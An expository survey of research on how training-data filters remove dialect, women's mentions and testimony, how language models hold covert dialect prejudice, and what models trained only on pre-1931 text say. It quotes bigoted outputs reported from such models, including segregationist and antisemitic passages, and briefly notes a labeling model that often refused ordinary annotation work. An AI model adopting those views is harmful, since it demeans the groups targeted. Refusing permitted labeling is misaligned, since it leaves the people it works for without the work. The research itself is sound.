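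The filter's treatment of personal writing is more relevant to testimony. Opinion pieces that used "I", "we" or "you" scored five points lower than those that did not, other things being equal. In a separate test on essays from an English exam, the filter's scores depended far more on the topic than on the examiners' grades. Essays on whether advertisements exaggerate scored about 69 points higher than essays on whether to travel in a group, a question that tended to draw out personal experiences. The filter also rated unreliable news sites as highly as reliable ones.

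The evidence on personal writing is mixed, because a larger study found that filters tended to keep a higher share of individuals' pages than of organizations'. *AboutMe* (Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues, 2024) collected 10.3 million websites whose creators describe themselves, and applied ten quality and language filters to a page from each. One widely used set of rules removed 25.9% of individuals' pages and 28.3% of organizations' pages. Lucy and colleagues had expected the filters to favor organizations, which can afford editors, but many of the organizations were shops, whose pages tend to be short and repetitive.

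Removal rates also varied by region, with one tool for detecting English 2.4 times as likely to remove a page connected with East Asia as one connected with Northern Europe. Some of the Asian pages mixed English with another language, and others contained names that the tools did not recognize as English. Such a filter could remove a first-person account by someone who moves between languages, even if its content is mild.

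Lucy and colleagues' results are also relevant to the claim that modern histories can replace offensive originals, which is true only if filters keep the histories. If a developer kept only the top-scoring tenth of pages, two of the quality filters would keep 30% and 34% of the pages from self-described historians' sites. This is encouraging, but a historian's website may contain little history, and a separate toxicity filter could still remove pages that the quality filter kept.

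### Mentions of women

Stranisci and Hardmeier counted mentions of known people rather than studying dialects. The table gives the percentage of mentions that each filter removed from their samples of the 2024 web. "Postcolonial" covers people from formerly colonized countries and minorities in Western countries, such as African Americans.

| Filter | Western men | Western women | Postcolonial men | Postcolonial women |
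|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4's word list | 2.3 | 4.2 | 1.6 | 3.0 |
| Hate-speech word list | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Perspective API | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| Dolma's toxicity classifier | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Profanity-check (a toxicity classifier) | 0.21 | 0.89 | 0.22 | 0.52 |
| Quality filter based on Wikipedia | 15.1 | 12.7 | 17.2 | 11.2 |
| Quality filter based on Reddit links | 44.6 | 33.1 | 42.6 | 33.4 |

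The word lists and toxicity classifiers mostly removed mentions of women at higher rates than mentions of men, while the quality filters did the reverse. Pornography explains some of the difference, since pornographic actor was the most common occupation among the Western women the lists and classifiers flagged. Origin had a less consistent effect, though the hate-speech list removed mentions of postcolonial women at about twice the rate of mentions of Western men.

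The choice of classifier also determines which sentences are removed. Profanity-check flagged only 36% of the sentences that Dolma's classifier flagged. A developer who swaps one for the other will remove a largely different set of sentences, though the model card might describe either filter as removing toxic content.

Stranisci and Hardmeier identified people using the database Wikidata, so these counts cover only people prominent enough to have an entry there. They provide little evidence about whether filters remove a page where an unknown woman describes how her employer treated her.

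### What the trained models lose

In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) trained models with 1.4 billion parameters on C4 after removing documents that Perspective API scored above a threshold. Thresholds of 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05 left 85%, 57% and 22% of the documents. The same threshold can remove different amounts of text in different pipelines, and Longpre and colleagues removed far more of C4 with a threshold of 0.3. The table shows each model's loss on held-out C4 documents.

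| Training data | Loss on documents scoring below 0.1 | Loss on documents scoring 0.5 or more |
|---|---|---|
| All of C4 | 2.30 | 2.62 |
| Threshold 0.2 | 2.33 | 3.16 |
| Threshold 0.1 | 2.32 | 3.28 |
| Threshold 0.05 | 2.47 | 3.52 |
| All of C4, smaller model (417 million parameters) | 2.55 | 2.91 |

The strictest filter made the model much worse at predicting documents that Perspective API rates as toxic. The probability the model gave to the correct next token fell by a factor of about 2.5 on average. The mildest filter alone produced more than half of the increase in loss on these documents, but barely affected the model's predictions on other documents.

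The last row is a useful control. Welbl and colleagues say that the small model is about as good on C4 overall as the most heavily filtered one, but it is far better on the toxic documents. General weakness therefore does not explain the filtered model's gap on toxic text.

Perspective API scores some harmless documents as toxic. Among passages from Welbl and colleagues' most heavily filtered model that still scored above 0.5 for toxicity, 30% contained the word "gay". Human raters judged most of the high-scoring passages from strongly detoxified models to be non-toxic. A developer who kept tightening the filter to lower the score would increasingly be removing text about gay people.

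Filtering also affected groups unequally. The unfiltered model predicted Wikipedia sentences about female and male actors almost equally well, with losses of 3.414 and 3.412. Filtering raised both losses, but the loss for female actors rose more. Among ethnic groups, the largest increase was for sentences about Hispanic Americans, which the unfiltered model had predicted best. On tweets, the unfiltered model's loss was 5.53 for African American English and 4.77 for White-aligned English, and filtering widened that gap.

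Xu and colleagues found similar effects when they applied four methods of making output less toxic to GPT-2 medium after it had been trained. For three of the methods, they measured perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss, so a higher number means worse prediction. Steering the model with a toxicity classifier multiplied perplexity by 2.1 on harmless tweets in White-aligned English and by 4.3 on harmless tweets that mention minorities.

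Another method can be applied at different strengths. Without it, the model's perplexity on African American English was about three times its perplexity on White-aligned English, and at the strongest setting tested, the ratio rose to almost 400. The test used pairs of tweets with the same meaning, one in each dialect, so subject matter can't explain the difference. Crowdworkers who compared continuations of such tweets also rated the detoxified models' writing lower in quality when the prompt was in African American English, and the models tended to change the subject.

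GPT-2 dates from 2019 and Welbl and colleagues' models from 2021, so it is uncertain how large these gaps would be in a current model. Scale probably helps, because larger models predict African American English better than smaller ones. The audits of what filters delete are more up to date, since Deas and colleagues checked Dodge and colleagues' findings on newer corpora and filters, and Stranisci and Hardmeier tested C4's list on recent web pages.

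### From missing testimony to moral reasoning

These measurements do not test moral reasoning. Loss measures how well a model predicts a tweet, and a model could predict a complaint about a landlord well without recognizing that the landlord did anything wrong, or predict it poorly because of its spelling and still understand it.

Welbl and colleagues trained a toxicity detector on each model's internal activations, which is the closest either experiment comes to testing harm recognition. The detector's F1 score, which combines the share of toxic comments it catches with the share of its flags that are correct, fell from 0.78 for the unfiltered model to 0.73 for the most heavily filtered one. Longpre and colleagues later found a drop in toxicity identification as well. But the drop Welbl and colleagues found came from an extreme filter that removed 78% of the documents, and their test concerned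 rude comments, which a model can detect without any testimony from the people they hurt.

People who suffer a harm often notice it before others do, and their testimony can explain why a remark or a rule that looks harmless is not. The women who first described sexual harassment at work had to write about sex, and C4's rule would delete any account that used the word "sex". If a filter removes enough of these accounts, a model might learn the harms that already have names and miss those that only the victims have described. This is plausible. The audits make the removal credible by showing that filters delete harmless text about sexuality and minorities, but the effect on models needs an experiment. Researchers could train one model with such accounts and one without, then ask both to find the harm in polite documents that neither had seen.

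Even then, the result might depend on how much of the testimony appears elsewhere. Court judgments and newspaper articles often repeat what a victim said in more formal language, which quality filters tend to keep. The model may therefore lose little about a well-documented harm like workplace harassment, but more about a harm that hardly anyone outside the affected group has written about, since the original accounts may be the only record.

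### Prejudice beneath polite answers

A model can give admirable answers about a group and still judge its members harshly. Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) demonstrated this in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* by adapting a method from the study of human prejudice. In prompts that did not mention race, they gave a model a text and asked it to complete a sentence such as "a person who says this tends to be …". Some tests used 2,019 tweets in African American English and their standard English translations. One pair begins "I be so happy when I wake up" and "I am so happy when I wake up".

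For each pair, the comparison comes down to

log(probability of the trait after the African American English text / probability of the trait after the standard English text)

A positive average for "lazy", for example, means the model associates laziness more with speakers of African American English. Hofmann and colleagues tested 12 models, the newest of which was GPT-4, with adjectives that psychologists have used since 1933 to record Americans' racial stereotypes.

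GPT-2, RoBERTa and T5 associated African American English most strongly with adjectives that included "ignorant", "lazy" and "stupid", which were also among the top five that people chose for African Americans in 1933 and 1951. When Hofmann and colleagues asked explicitly about African Americans, the answers were much more favorable, and GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 gave only positive adjectives, such as "brilliant".

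The prejudice also affected the models' decisions. In invented trials where the only evidence was a statement by the defendant, the models convicted 68.7% of the time if the statement was in African American English and 62.1% if it was in standard English. For defendants who had committed first-degree murder, they chose the death penalty 27.7% of the time if the statement was in African American English and 22.8% if it was in standard English. A general bias against nonstandard writing is not enough to explain these results, because texts in other dialects, such as Appalachian English, and texts with random errors did not produce the same stereotypes as strongly.

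Post-training did not remove the prejudice against speakers of the dialect. Hofmann and colleagues compared GPT-3 with GPT-3.5, its successor trained on human feedback, by scoring the adjectives each model associated with African Americans from −2 (very negative) to 2 (very positive). When African Americans were named explicitly, the average score rose from 0.22 to 1.05. For speakers of the dialect, it was −1.15 for GPT-3 and −1.03 for GPT-3.5, a difference that was not statistically significant, so a developer who tested only the model's stated views would have missed the remaining prejudice.

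This matters for judging the past as well as for hiring and trials. A model that associates a dialect's grammar with ignorance may give its speakers' evidence too little weight, and some testimony about slavery survives only in dialect. A model could condemn slavery in every direct answer and still rate a planter's letter as more credible than the account of someone he had enslaved. Hofmann and colleagues did not test this, but it would be easy to test with their method, by giving a model the same testimony in two dialects and asking how credible each version is.

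Hofmann and colleagues suggest that data filtering and human feedback remove overt racism, which developers know to look for, but leave covert racism in place. They didn't vary the filtering, so this is a conjecture. If it is right, it gives little support to either side of the debate about old text. Filtering would change models' output more than their underlying judgments of people, but adding a lot of unlabeled text from the 1930s might strengthen the models' stereotypes, which agree most closely with those of that period.

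Later studies confirm the dialect prejudice but disagree about whether models respond more favorably when the group is named. Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026), in *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, had Llama-3.1-8B, DeepSeek-V3 and a small GPT-4-series model rate tweets from 1 to 5 on 12 traits. The models rated African American English lower on traits such as intelligence and politeness, and the gap grew when they were shown both dialect versions of a tweet together, as a model might be when ranking job applicants. Naming the dialect widened the gap further, whereas Hofmann and colleagues had found more favorable answers when they named the group. The two tests are not quite the same, since one named a dialect and the other a race. But *Aligning to What?* (2025) also asked about African Americans by name, and all of its models gave unfavorable answers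 on average.

Part of the cause may lie in post-training. Developers often grade the assistant's answers with a reward model, a separate model trained to predict which answers people prefer. According to *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026), earlier research found that reward models often score text in African American English lower and are about 4% less accurate on it. If so, restoring the dialect to the pretraining data would not be enough, because the reward model could push the assistant away from it again.

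### Would better classifiers solve the problem?

One could object that the audits measure the mistakes of bad filters. Welbl and colleagues themselves say that less biased classifiers may avoid the trade-off between less toxicity and fair coverage.

There is some evidence that filters can avoid treating groups unequally. In Stranisci and Hardmeier's test, Perspective API with a threshold of 0.8 removed between 0.11% and 0.13% of mentions in each of the four groups, so a lenient filter can remove little text and treat groups almost equally, at least for well-known people. Dolma's developers checked their toxicity classifier on several dialects of English before using it, which few developers report doing. Three of the 16 filters that Deas and colleagues tested did not favor White Mainstream English, so the bias is evidently not inherent in filtering. However, two of those three used Wikipedia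 as a model of good writing, and filters of that kind let most toxic text through.

Better labels should also help. Sap and colleagues proposed prompting annotators to consider the writer's dialect and race before judging a comment. This could reduce errors on words that are slurs from a stranger but friendly between Black speakers. However, careful labeling costs more, and Xu and colleagues noted in 2021 that methods for training a fair classifier on biased labels were still far from perfect.

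Developers can also try to correct the finished model. Kondapally and colleagues fine-tuned models to give both versions of a tweet the same scores. This reduced the gap in scores on some traits when the models were given one tweet at a time, but not consistently when they were given both versions side by side.

Reducing a classifier's dialect bias would do less to protect testimony that quotes abuse. Frederick Douglass wrote his *Narrative* in standard English, so even eliminating that bias would not help keep it in the training data. A classifier that flags the abuse he quotes from his enslavers is correct about those words, so to keep the book, the filter has to account for why he quotes them. Averaging scores over a whole document can keep a speech with a few quoted lines, but it works less well for testimony that reports abuse on every page.

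## Audits of how filters treat old books and newspapers

Most toxicity classifiers learn from recent online comments, so they can misjudge nineteenth-century text in many new ways. In *Toxicity of the Commons*, Arnett, Jones and colleagues (2024) tested one of these classifiers on copyright-free books and newspapers, mostly from the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, and then built a replacement. They did the work for PleIAs, a French company that assembles open training data. Like the audits of modern web text, theirs examines what a filter would delete and does not measure what a model loses as a result.

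### A web classifier on old text

Many of the passages that the web classifier scored as most toxic were harmless. It scored some Bible verses about food and tithes at 0.99 out of 1. Arnett and colleagues suspect that the verses' archaic English was too unlike the comments used to train the classifier. A French text about inscriptions on church bells scored 0.97. It is mostly in capital letters, which tended to raise scores, and poor digitization had garbled its accents.

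The classifier was also too sensitive to single words such as "fear" and "army". In one newspaper passage, these words came from a remark on railroad discipline and a comparison between census takers and the standing army. A report about a drunken man who attacked his mother with a razor scored 0.99, although it describes the crime without approving of it. Word lists have the same weakness. In one collection of old newspapers, "bitch" always referred to a female dog or another animal.

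These are selected examples from one classifier, and Arnett and colleagues do not report how often it was wrong. The examples suggest that scripture and crime reports are the old text most at risk. Americans on both sides of the slavery debate argued from the Bible, and abolitionists relied heavily on reports of violence, so a filter that mistakes such text for abuse could remove a good deal of that debate.

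### Scoring beliefs instead of words

The replacement classifier, Celadon, scores each passage for violence and for four kinds of prejudice: race or origin, gender or sexuality, religion, and disability. A passage gets 0 if it mentions a prejudice or a violent act without promoting it, 1 if it implies a prejudice, and 2 if it states one clearly but without aggression. It gets 3 if it promotes hatred or the superiority of one group, calls for violence, or makes a persuasive case for a stereotype.

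The people who set the standard ignored slurs when they scored passages. On this scale, Taney's opinion in *Dred Scott* should get a 3 for race and Douglass's speech against it should get a 0. A word-based filter would probably reverse those scores.

The scale was harder to apply than to define. The human annotators scored only 15 passages, as a reference for the automatic labels. They gave a 2 for racial bias to a newspaper article about Southern whites who refused manual labor and lived off the work of Black people, even though they noted that the article criticized this system. They gave a 3 for gender bias to a column advising women how to stay slender, the same score that a call for violence against women would get.

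A language model, Llama 3.1, then labeled two million passages from 13 collections in nine languages. Arnett and colleagues chose it because its scores matched the human scores most closely. GPT-3.5 tended to score too low, while Claude 3 Haiku often scored too high and was the most likely to refuse.

Llama also misread some passages. In one, a Southern writer complained that Northerners held most federal offices and that some of the best had gone to Black people. Llama gave the passage a 3 for racial discrimination, citing both the remark about Black officeholders and a supposed claim that Southerners were inferior. The score is defensible, but the second reason reverses the writer's position.

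Another example is an anti-Catholic forgery presented as a Jesuit oath to exterminate Protestants. Llama gave it a 3 for violence and listed heretics, Protestants and liberals among its targets, but it was meant to harm Catholics. Nothing in the wording reveals this, so a model needs to know the history to recognize the harm.

The same passage breaks off with a language model's refusal to continue. Arnett and colleagues had used a model to correct OCR errors, and that model most likely produced the refusal. Another example, which they also attribute to old American newspapers, describes a terrorist "radicalized online". Cleaning old text with a language model can evidently add modern text to it.

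### How well Celadon works

Celadon is a small model with about 140 million parameters, and it scores passages more than 40 times as fast as Llama. It trained on about 641,000 of Llama's labels. Harmless passages greatly outnumber harmful ones in the full collection, so Arnett and colleagues used only as many passages with no harm of any kind as passages with some. They also made mistakes at some score levels count more than others during training:

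weight(level) = 4 × log(1 + errors at that level) / (sum of log(1 + errors) over all four levels)

Levels where Celadon makes more mistakes therefore get more weight. Its overall accuracy is misleading. For disability it is 98.5%, but a classifier that gave every passage a 0 would be 98.0% accurate. The first column below is a fairer measure because it averages the accuracy at each of the four levels, so a classifier that always gave a 0 would get 25%. The other two columns are calculated from the published counts for about 133,000 test passages.

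| Category | Average accuracy | Passages labeled 0 that Celadon scored higher | Passages labeled 3 that Celadon scored 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race or origin | 73.4% | 2.3% | 21.2% |
| Gender or sexuality | 71.4% | 2.3% | 10.9% |
| Religion | 72.9% | 3.9% | 12.4% |
| Disability | 69.7% | 0.7% | 23.7% |
| Violence | 74.5% | 15.6% | 4.1% |

These figures measure agreement with Llama, so they count Celadon as correct when it repeats Llama's mistakes. Celadon detected no racism in about a fifth of the passages that Llama rated most racist, but it flagged some violence in almost a sixth of the passages where Llama flagged none.

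A developer who deleted everything that Celadon scored above 0 would therefore remove a lot of harmless text about violence and miss some of the worst racism. In the literature on slavery, this would tend to remove more writing by the abolitionists Weld and Douglass than by Fitzhugh, who defended slavery, because Weld and Douglass describe far more violence. Arnett and colleagues did not intend Celadon for this, but anyone can download it and use it that way.

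### When most of what a filter removes is harmless

Even a low rate of false alarms can do a lot of damage when toxic text is rare. Here is an invented example. Suppose a collection has a million documents, 2% of them toxic, and a filter catches 90% of the toxic ones. It removes 18,000 of the 20,000 toxic documents. What else it removes depends on how often it flags the 980,000 harmless ones:

harmless share of removals = false alarms / (false alarms + toxic documents caught)

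If the filter wrongly flags 1% of the harmless documents, it removes 9,800 of them, and about 35% of everything it removes is harmless. If the collection instead consists of old text and the rate of false alarms rises to 15%, the filter removes 147,000 harmless documents, about 89% of its removals, even though it catches toxic text just as well as before.

If the false alarms were random, a model would still train on 85% of the harmless documents and might lose little. It would lose more if the false alarms were concentrated in a few kinds of writing, as the web classifier's mistakes seem to be. A filter could then remove most of a period's descriptions of violence but keep its farming advice.

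Raising the cutoff so that a filter removed only passages Celadon scored 2 or 3 for violence would lower its false alarm rate from 15.6% to 2.6%. The filter would still catch 86% of the passages that Llama labeled 3.

### Warnings and rewrites instead of deletion

Arnett and colleagues consider removing too much text almost as harmful as removing too little. Copyright-free text is scarce, and much of its value lies in its historical context. *Detoxifying the Commons*, a summary published with Celadon, adds that deletion can remove writing by and about marginalized groups.

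Their method adds up a passage's five scores, for a total between 0 and 15. A language model rewrites passages that total 7 or more. Passages that total 4 to 6, or that score 3 in one category and 0 in the rest, stay in the training data with a warning in front. Other passages stay as they are.

Each category can contribute at most 3 points, so the method rewrites a passage only if it scores in at least three categories. An article calling for a lynching could score 3 for race and 3 for violence and still receive only a warning, as could a proslavery tract that scored only for race.

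Filters may be more likely to flag testimony. Harriet Jacobs, who escaped from slavery in North Carolina, wrote in *Incidents in the Life of a Slave Girl* (1861) about racism, sexual harassment, beatings and the hypocrisy of Christian slaveholders. If Celadon misclassified her descriptions as approval, a single passage could score in four categories.

Llama writes the warnings, which give ethical, legal or cultural reasons why a passage may be harmful. The stated aim is to help models reason about harmful content, so this is one of the few filtering methods designed with something like moral reasoning in mind. But the warning in a published example is shallow. In the passage, a witness describes a night when a young woman complained of stomach trouble, went outside alone and apparently gave birth in secret. The warning mentions only the disturbing discovery of a child in the yard, not why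 she might have hidden the birth or how people at the time would have judged her.

The examples of rewriting are more worrying. One, a rewrite of the article about Southern whites who would not work, replaces "whites" with "wealthy landowners" and "blacks" with "laborers", which turns a criticism of a racial order into a complaint about class. A model trained on the rewrite could not learn from it that a writer of the time had attacked the idea that manual labor was beneath white people.

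Another rewrite changes an article from about 1889 on John Mercer Langston, a Black candidate for Congress from Virginia. Langston's supporters said his opponents had stolen votes, and the House of Representatives seated him in 1890. In the rewrite, the opponents only "mishandled" the votes. The original also uses a slur to joke that the administration was good at "disposing of" Black politicians in a way that pleased white Republicans. The rewrite removes the slur but also reverses the meaning, crediting the administration with a talent for "addressing the concerns of African American leaders".

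According to *Detoxifying the Commons*, only about 1% of the data needed rewriting, so the warnings may matter more than the rewriting. The paper leaves to future work the question of whether the procedure makes models less harmful.

### What the makers of historical collections decided

PleIAs applied this approach to its own collection of about two trillion tokens of openly usable text, which includes old books and newspapers in many languages. In *Common Corpus*, Langlais, Chizhov and colleagues (2025) say they filtered the old text because norms have changed and they expected models trained on it to reproduce harmful language. They trained two models on the corpus and tested them on grammar, story endings, and cause and effect, but these tests can't show how the filtering affected moral reasoning.

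*The Common Pile v0.1* (2025), another open collection, prepared its training set more conventionally and chose filters separately for each source. For books published before 1929, it used a toxicity threshold of 0.1, the same as for modern open-access books, and a likelihood filter, which removes text that a language model finds improbable. Filtering removed 9% of the old books but 37% of their text by size. For the open-access books, it removed 15% of the documents but only 4% of the text. These figures combine the effects of all the filters, so they do not show how much the toxicity threshold removed.

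Dell, Carlson and colleagues (2023) built *American Stories* by extracting 65.6 billion tokens from nearly 20 million scans of American newspapers. They kept outdated and offensive language because removing it would make the collection useless for studying how language and attitudes changed.

Their advice on training is less consistent. They suggest using the text to teach language models about the past, but elsewhere recommend against training generative models on it. In their documentation, they urge caution about such training "without additional filtering". A developer who follows that advice has to choose a filter, and an ordinary web classifier may make the mistakes that Arnett and colleagues found.

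Cargnelutti, Brobston and colleagues (2026), in *Institutional Newspapers Pipeline*, released 16.3 billion tokens from Boston Public Library newspapers published between 1795 and 1930. They hope the text will improve AI training data, but they kept it in its original form to preserve its context and help researchers. In a notice, they warn of racism, sexism and colonial attitudes, and say that the collection does not give a balanced view of any topic.

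Cargnelutti and colleagues also matched the text against lists of terms for race, ethnicity, immigration and citizenship. Blocklists use the same technique to delete text, but here the matches help researchers find relevant articles. They call the matching naive and warn against using it to judge what a text means.

Harvard Library's books are a less certain case, but they probably still contain their offensive text. *Institutional Books 1.0* (2025) released 242 billion tokens from the library's collections, and *Institutional Books* (2026) is a further processed version with 217 billion tokens from 983,000 volumes. The newer release's list of contributions includes data for training a classifier to find endmatter, such as indexes, but no toxicity filter.

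The dataset makers who prepared text specifically for training filtered it, while those who also intended it for historians mostly published it with warnings. Neither group tested how its choice affected a model.

Even an unfiltered collection can lack important evidence. *American Stories* does not transcribe advertisements, the source of much of Weld's evidence, except when its software mistakes them for articles. The software also classed about 6% of articles as illegible, and the rate varied by place and period. In a test sample, it misread 8.9% of characters in newspapers from the 1850s but only 1.8% in those from the 1910s. A developer who filtered by scan quality could therefore lose more text from the 1850s, the decade of *Dred Scott*, than from later decades.

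### Dialect in old text

Old testimony in dialect poses another problem, because someone other than the speaker often chose the spelling. Between 1936 and 1938, the Federal Writers' Project, a government jobs program, interviewed more than 2,300 people who had been enslaved. Most of the interviewers were white, and many respelled what they heard to suggest an accent. The interviews record memories that survive nowhere else, but the spelling can reflect the interviewer's stereotypes as much as the speaker's voice. Some of the people interviewed were probably also careful about what they told a white stranger, as were the enslaved people Douglass described.

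Fiction raises a similar difficulty, because a filter that reacted to dialect spelling would treat Joel Chandler Harris's stories and Charles Chesnutt's alike. Harris, who was white, wrote his Uncle Remus stories in heavy dialect and often made plantation life look cozy. Chesnutt, a Black writer, used similar spelling in *The Conjure Woman* (1899), where an old man's tales reveal the cruelty of slavery to his white employers. The filter could also remove older regional English, such as the dialogue in Elizabeth Gaskell's *Mary Barton* (1848), where Manchester mill workers explain in Lancashire dialect what they think their employers owe them.

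Current filters often penalize African American English on the web, but they may not treat dialect as a white interviewer spelled it in 1937 the same way. Neither Arnett and colleagues nor Dell and colleagues measured how their tools treat dialect, and Cargnelutti and colleagues identified languages but not dialects within them. The way these tools work still suggests several risks.

A language filter that keeps only text it confidently identifies as English may drop heavily respelled dialect. *The Common Pile* avoided this for its pre-1929 books by not using a language filter on them, but its likelihood filter could have a similar effect, since unusual spellings are improbable. Cargnelutti and colleagues used the language in the library's catalog whenever a passage had fewer than 30 words or their software was less than 50% confident. A short dialect sketch in a Boston newspaper would therefore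 keep its English label, and they did not use the labels to delete text.

Tools that measure scan quality may also mistake carefully printed dialect for scanning errors. One tool that Langlais and colleagues used looks for stretches of text that a language identifier does not recognize, and treats them as signs of OCR errors.

Text-recognition software can also remove dialect without deleting any text. The software behind *American Stories* compares the image of each word with a dictionary of about 22,000 mostly modern terms and reads letter by letter only if nothing is similar enough, so it might turn "wuz" into "was". In an interview, this could remove some of the interviewer's caricature, but in Chesnutt's stories it would change the author's own words.

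Researchers could measure all of these effects with little effort by taking a few hundred of the interviews, making a second version of each in standard spelling, and running both through the same filters. Any difference in what the filters removed would be due to the spelling, since the two versions would describe the same events.

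## Models trained only on text from the past

Audits of old books and newspapers show what filters would delete, but not what a model would learn from that text. Several researchers have found part of the answer by training models only on old text. The training data for these "vintage models", as many researchers call them, contains a period's objectionable writing and none of the criticism that came later.

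Researchers have mostly built models trained only on text from the past for purposes other than studying moral reasoning. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, hope to find out whether a model can predict events that happened after its training text ends. Göttlich, Loibner and Voth, in *History LLMs*, want to reconstruct how people in the past thought. They compare a modern language model to a historian of the 1938 Munich Agreement, who can't forget the war that followed. Prompting can't remove that knowledge from a modern model either, so they trained Ranke-4B, a family of models whose training text stops at various dates between 1913 and 1946.

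### How researchers build them

Luo, Shinnick and colleagues trained TypewriterLM mainly on digitized books from Harvard's library (*A Language Model from 1913*, 2026). Kocur, working alone, trained three small Polish models for about $104 in computing (*Wieszcz-XIX*, 2026).

| Model | Parameters | Training text | Latest text |
|---|---|---|---|
| talkie | 13 billion | 260 billion tokens | 1930 |
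| TypewriterLM | 7.24 billion | 54 billion tokens | 1913 |
| Ranke-4B | 4 billion | 80 billion tokens | 1913 to 1946, depending on the version |
| Wieszcz-XIX (largest version) | 349 million | 6.7 billion tokens | 1918 |

Even talkie is small by current standards, since Reflection AI trained Beam on about 90 times as many tokens. Levine and colleagues planned to release a larger talkie, comparable to OpenAI's GPT-3, in the summer of 2026. That September, *Time Machine Experiments* (Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues, 2026) still described the 13-billion-parameter version as one of the largest historical-only models, so the larger one had probably not come out yet.

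The training text for talkie consists of English books, newspapers, periodicals, scientific journals, patents and court opinions. It stops at the end of 1930 because US copyright still protects later works. It probably includes *Dred Scott* and the books by Fitzhugh, Weld and Douglass, which are long out of copyright.

The published descriptions of talkie, TypewriterLM and Wieszcz-XIX don't mention a toxicity filter. Some filtering may have happened earlier, because Levine and colleagues drew on collections like the Common Pile, whose makers applied a strict toxicity threshold to old books in their own training set. Still, these models are probably the closest available to models trained on unfiltered old text.

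Their makers filtered text by date instead, but imperfectly. TypewriterLM's filter dated a long-running series by the year it began. The *Journal of the House of Representatives* began in 1789, so volumes from the 1960s or later got through, and an early version of the model could describe the Civil Rights Act of 1964. Levine and colleagues removed documents containing anachronistic phrases, but talkie can still give some details of the Second World War and the United Nations.

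Luo and colleagues warn that later social values, as well as later facts, could leak into a model trained on old text. A fact from the wrong decade is easy to spot, but they say values are harder to detect because someone has to ask the right questions and judge the answers. If talkie gives a tolerant answer, the source might be a reformer writing in 1900 or a page from 1960 that was included in the training data by mistake.

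Post-training can also make a model more modern. Levine and colleagues avoided ordinary chat data because it would have taught talkie modern facts and a modern idea of how an assistant behaves. Instead, they fine-tuned talkie on questions and answers made from etiquette manuals, letter-writing guides, cookbooks, encyclopedias and collections of fables. But they then used a current model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, to grade talkie's answers for preference training, and finished with practice conversations between talkie and Claude Opus 4.6. They acknowledge that this made talkie's behavior less true to its period, and a smaller version wrote in listicles after preference training.

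The grader's job was to rate how well talkie followed instructions, but the grader's own values could have affected the ratings, which would presumably have made talkie's opinions milder. A bigoted answer is therefore fairly good evidence of what talkie learned from old text, and stronger evidence than a tolerant answer.

Luo and colleagues used a stricter method. They built each example answer from an old passage and kept it only if

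words in the answer ⊆ words in the passage ∪ common function words

Every word in the answer had to appear in the passage or on a short list of words like "the" and "this", apart from small corrections to scanning errors and word endings. An answer based on a page of Fitzhugh could call slavery cruel only if Fitzhugh had used that word on the page. This kind of post-training adds almost no moral vocabulary beyond what the old text contains. A modern model wrote many of the questions, but people checked those for knowledge from later periods.

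### What the models write about race, sex and religion

talkie's opinions on race are often those of a segregationist. Polay, Farr and Jack, in *The Archive is Not a Toy*, asked whether it would let a Black professor teach its child. It refused, called the association "injurious" to the child and said that Black professors should teach only Black pupils. It also wrote that women are intellectually inferior to men. When Yakura and colleagues had it complete a sentence about marriage between people of different races, it called such marriages unsuccessful because "differences of race are hostile to harmony in marriage".

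That last answer is as polite as Taney's opinion in *Dred Scott*, so a filter that looks for abusive language would probably keep it.

A single answer can make talkie seem more consistent than it is. Yakura and colleagues sampled its response to each of their moral questions 25 times. On both euthanasia and hitting children who misbehave, some answers were in favor and others were against. One would expect this from a model trained on many authors who disagreed.

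Kocur gave two of the Polish base models the heading "The Jewish question in Galicia", a phrase that Polish newspapers of the time used. The one with 107 million parameters wrote about a stock figure of the period's antisemitism, a Jewish tavern-keeper who spreads drunkenness and is unfit for public office. The largest model wrote something resembling a population study, which put the number of foreign Jews in the province at about 700,000 and, three lines later, the total number of Jews there at 82,000.

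The second passage shows that a model can learn to express prejudice in respectable language as well as in insults. But these are single samples, and the heading prompted the model to write about the topic. To find out how often prejudice appears unprompted, Kocur gave the largest model 2,577 neutral openings from documents that named no national, ethnic or religious group. The model mentioned such a group in 320 of its continuations (12.4%). Kocur read a random 32 of these and judged three to be prejudiced.

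If those 32 are typical, about 1.2% of all the neutral openings led to a prejudiced passage:

0.124 × (3 / 32) ≈ 0.012

The estimate is very rough because it rests on only three cases, and Kocur gives an interval that spans a factor of seven. The screen's word list also covers only nations, ethnic groups and religions, so it would miss contempt for women. Even so, the result suggests that most of what a model learns from old newspapers is harmless, like most of their content. For example, when given the prompt "We are informed from Warsaw that", the largest model continued with a birth announcement for an officer's son.

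Kocur also tried to automate the judging by giving five current language models, including DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Mistral Large, a written definition of prejudice and 301 continuations that an earlier version of the word list had flagged. One model labeled 6.3% of them as prejudiced and another 39.9%. The models' agreement with Kocur on the 27 passages both had judged ranged from hardly better than chance to moderate, but that is too few passages to determine which judge was best.

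This is one of the few tests of whether current models can recognize harm in old prose, and the models did not do well. The passages were hard because they were fragments of machine-written Polish in century-old spelling, and the test can't show whether filtering contributed to the disagreement. Still, developers can't assume that a current model will label old text reliably. Arnett and colleagues relied on Llama for this kind of labeling.

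There is little evidence on the other two models. Luo and colleagues report no test of TypewriterLM on moral questions and only warn that it may write things people now find offensive. Göttlich and colleagues say that models like Ranke-4B reproduce the moral judgments of a period more reliably than modern models given special prompts, but they give no figures in their article.

### Questions the past would not have understood

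A model trained only on historical text can also misinterpret a question that depends on a later event or concept. Kocur's largest model confidently dated the fall of the Berlin Wall to 1896, describing it as a building collapse that killed a crown prince. It dated Poland's entry into the European Union to 1669, treating the union as a dynastic one.

Moral questions can go wrong in the same way. Yakura and colleagues found that talkie treated the phrase "to end a pregnancy" as meaning giving birth, so they had to add the word "deliberately". If a researcher asked talkie about sexual harassment, it might give a sensible answer to a different question. A researcher who didn't notice would judge the model anachronistically.

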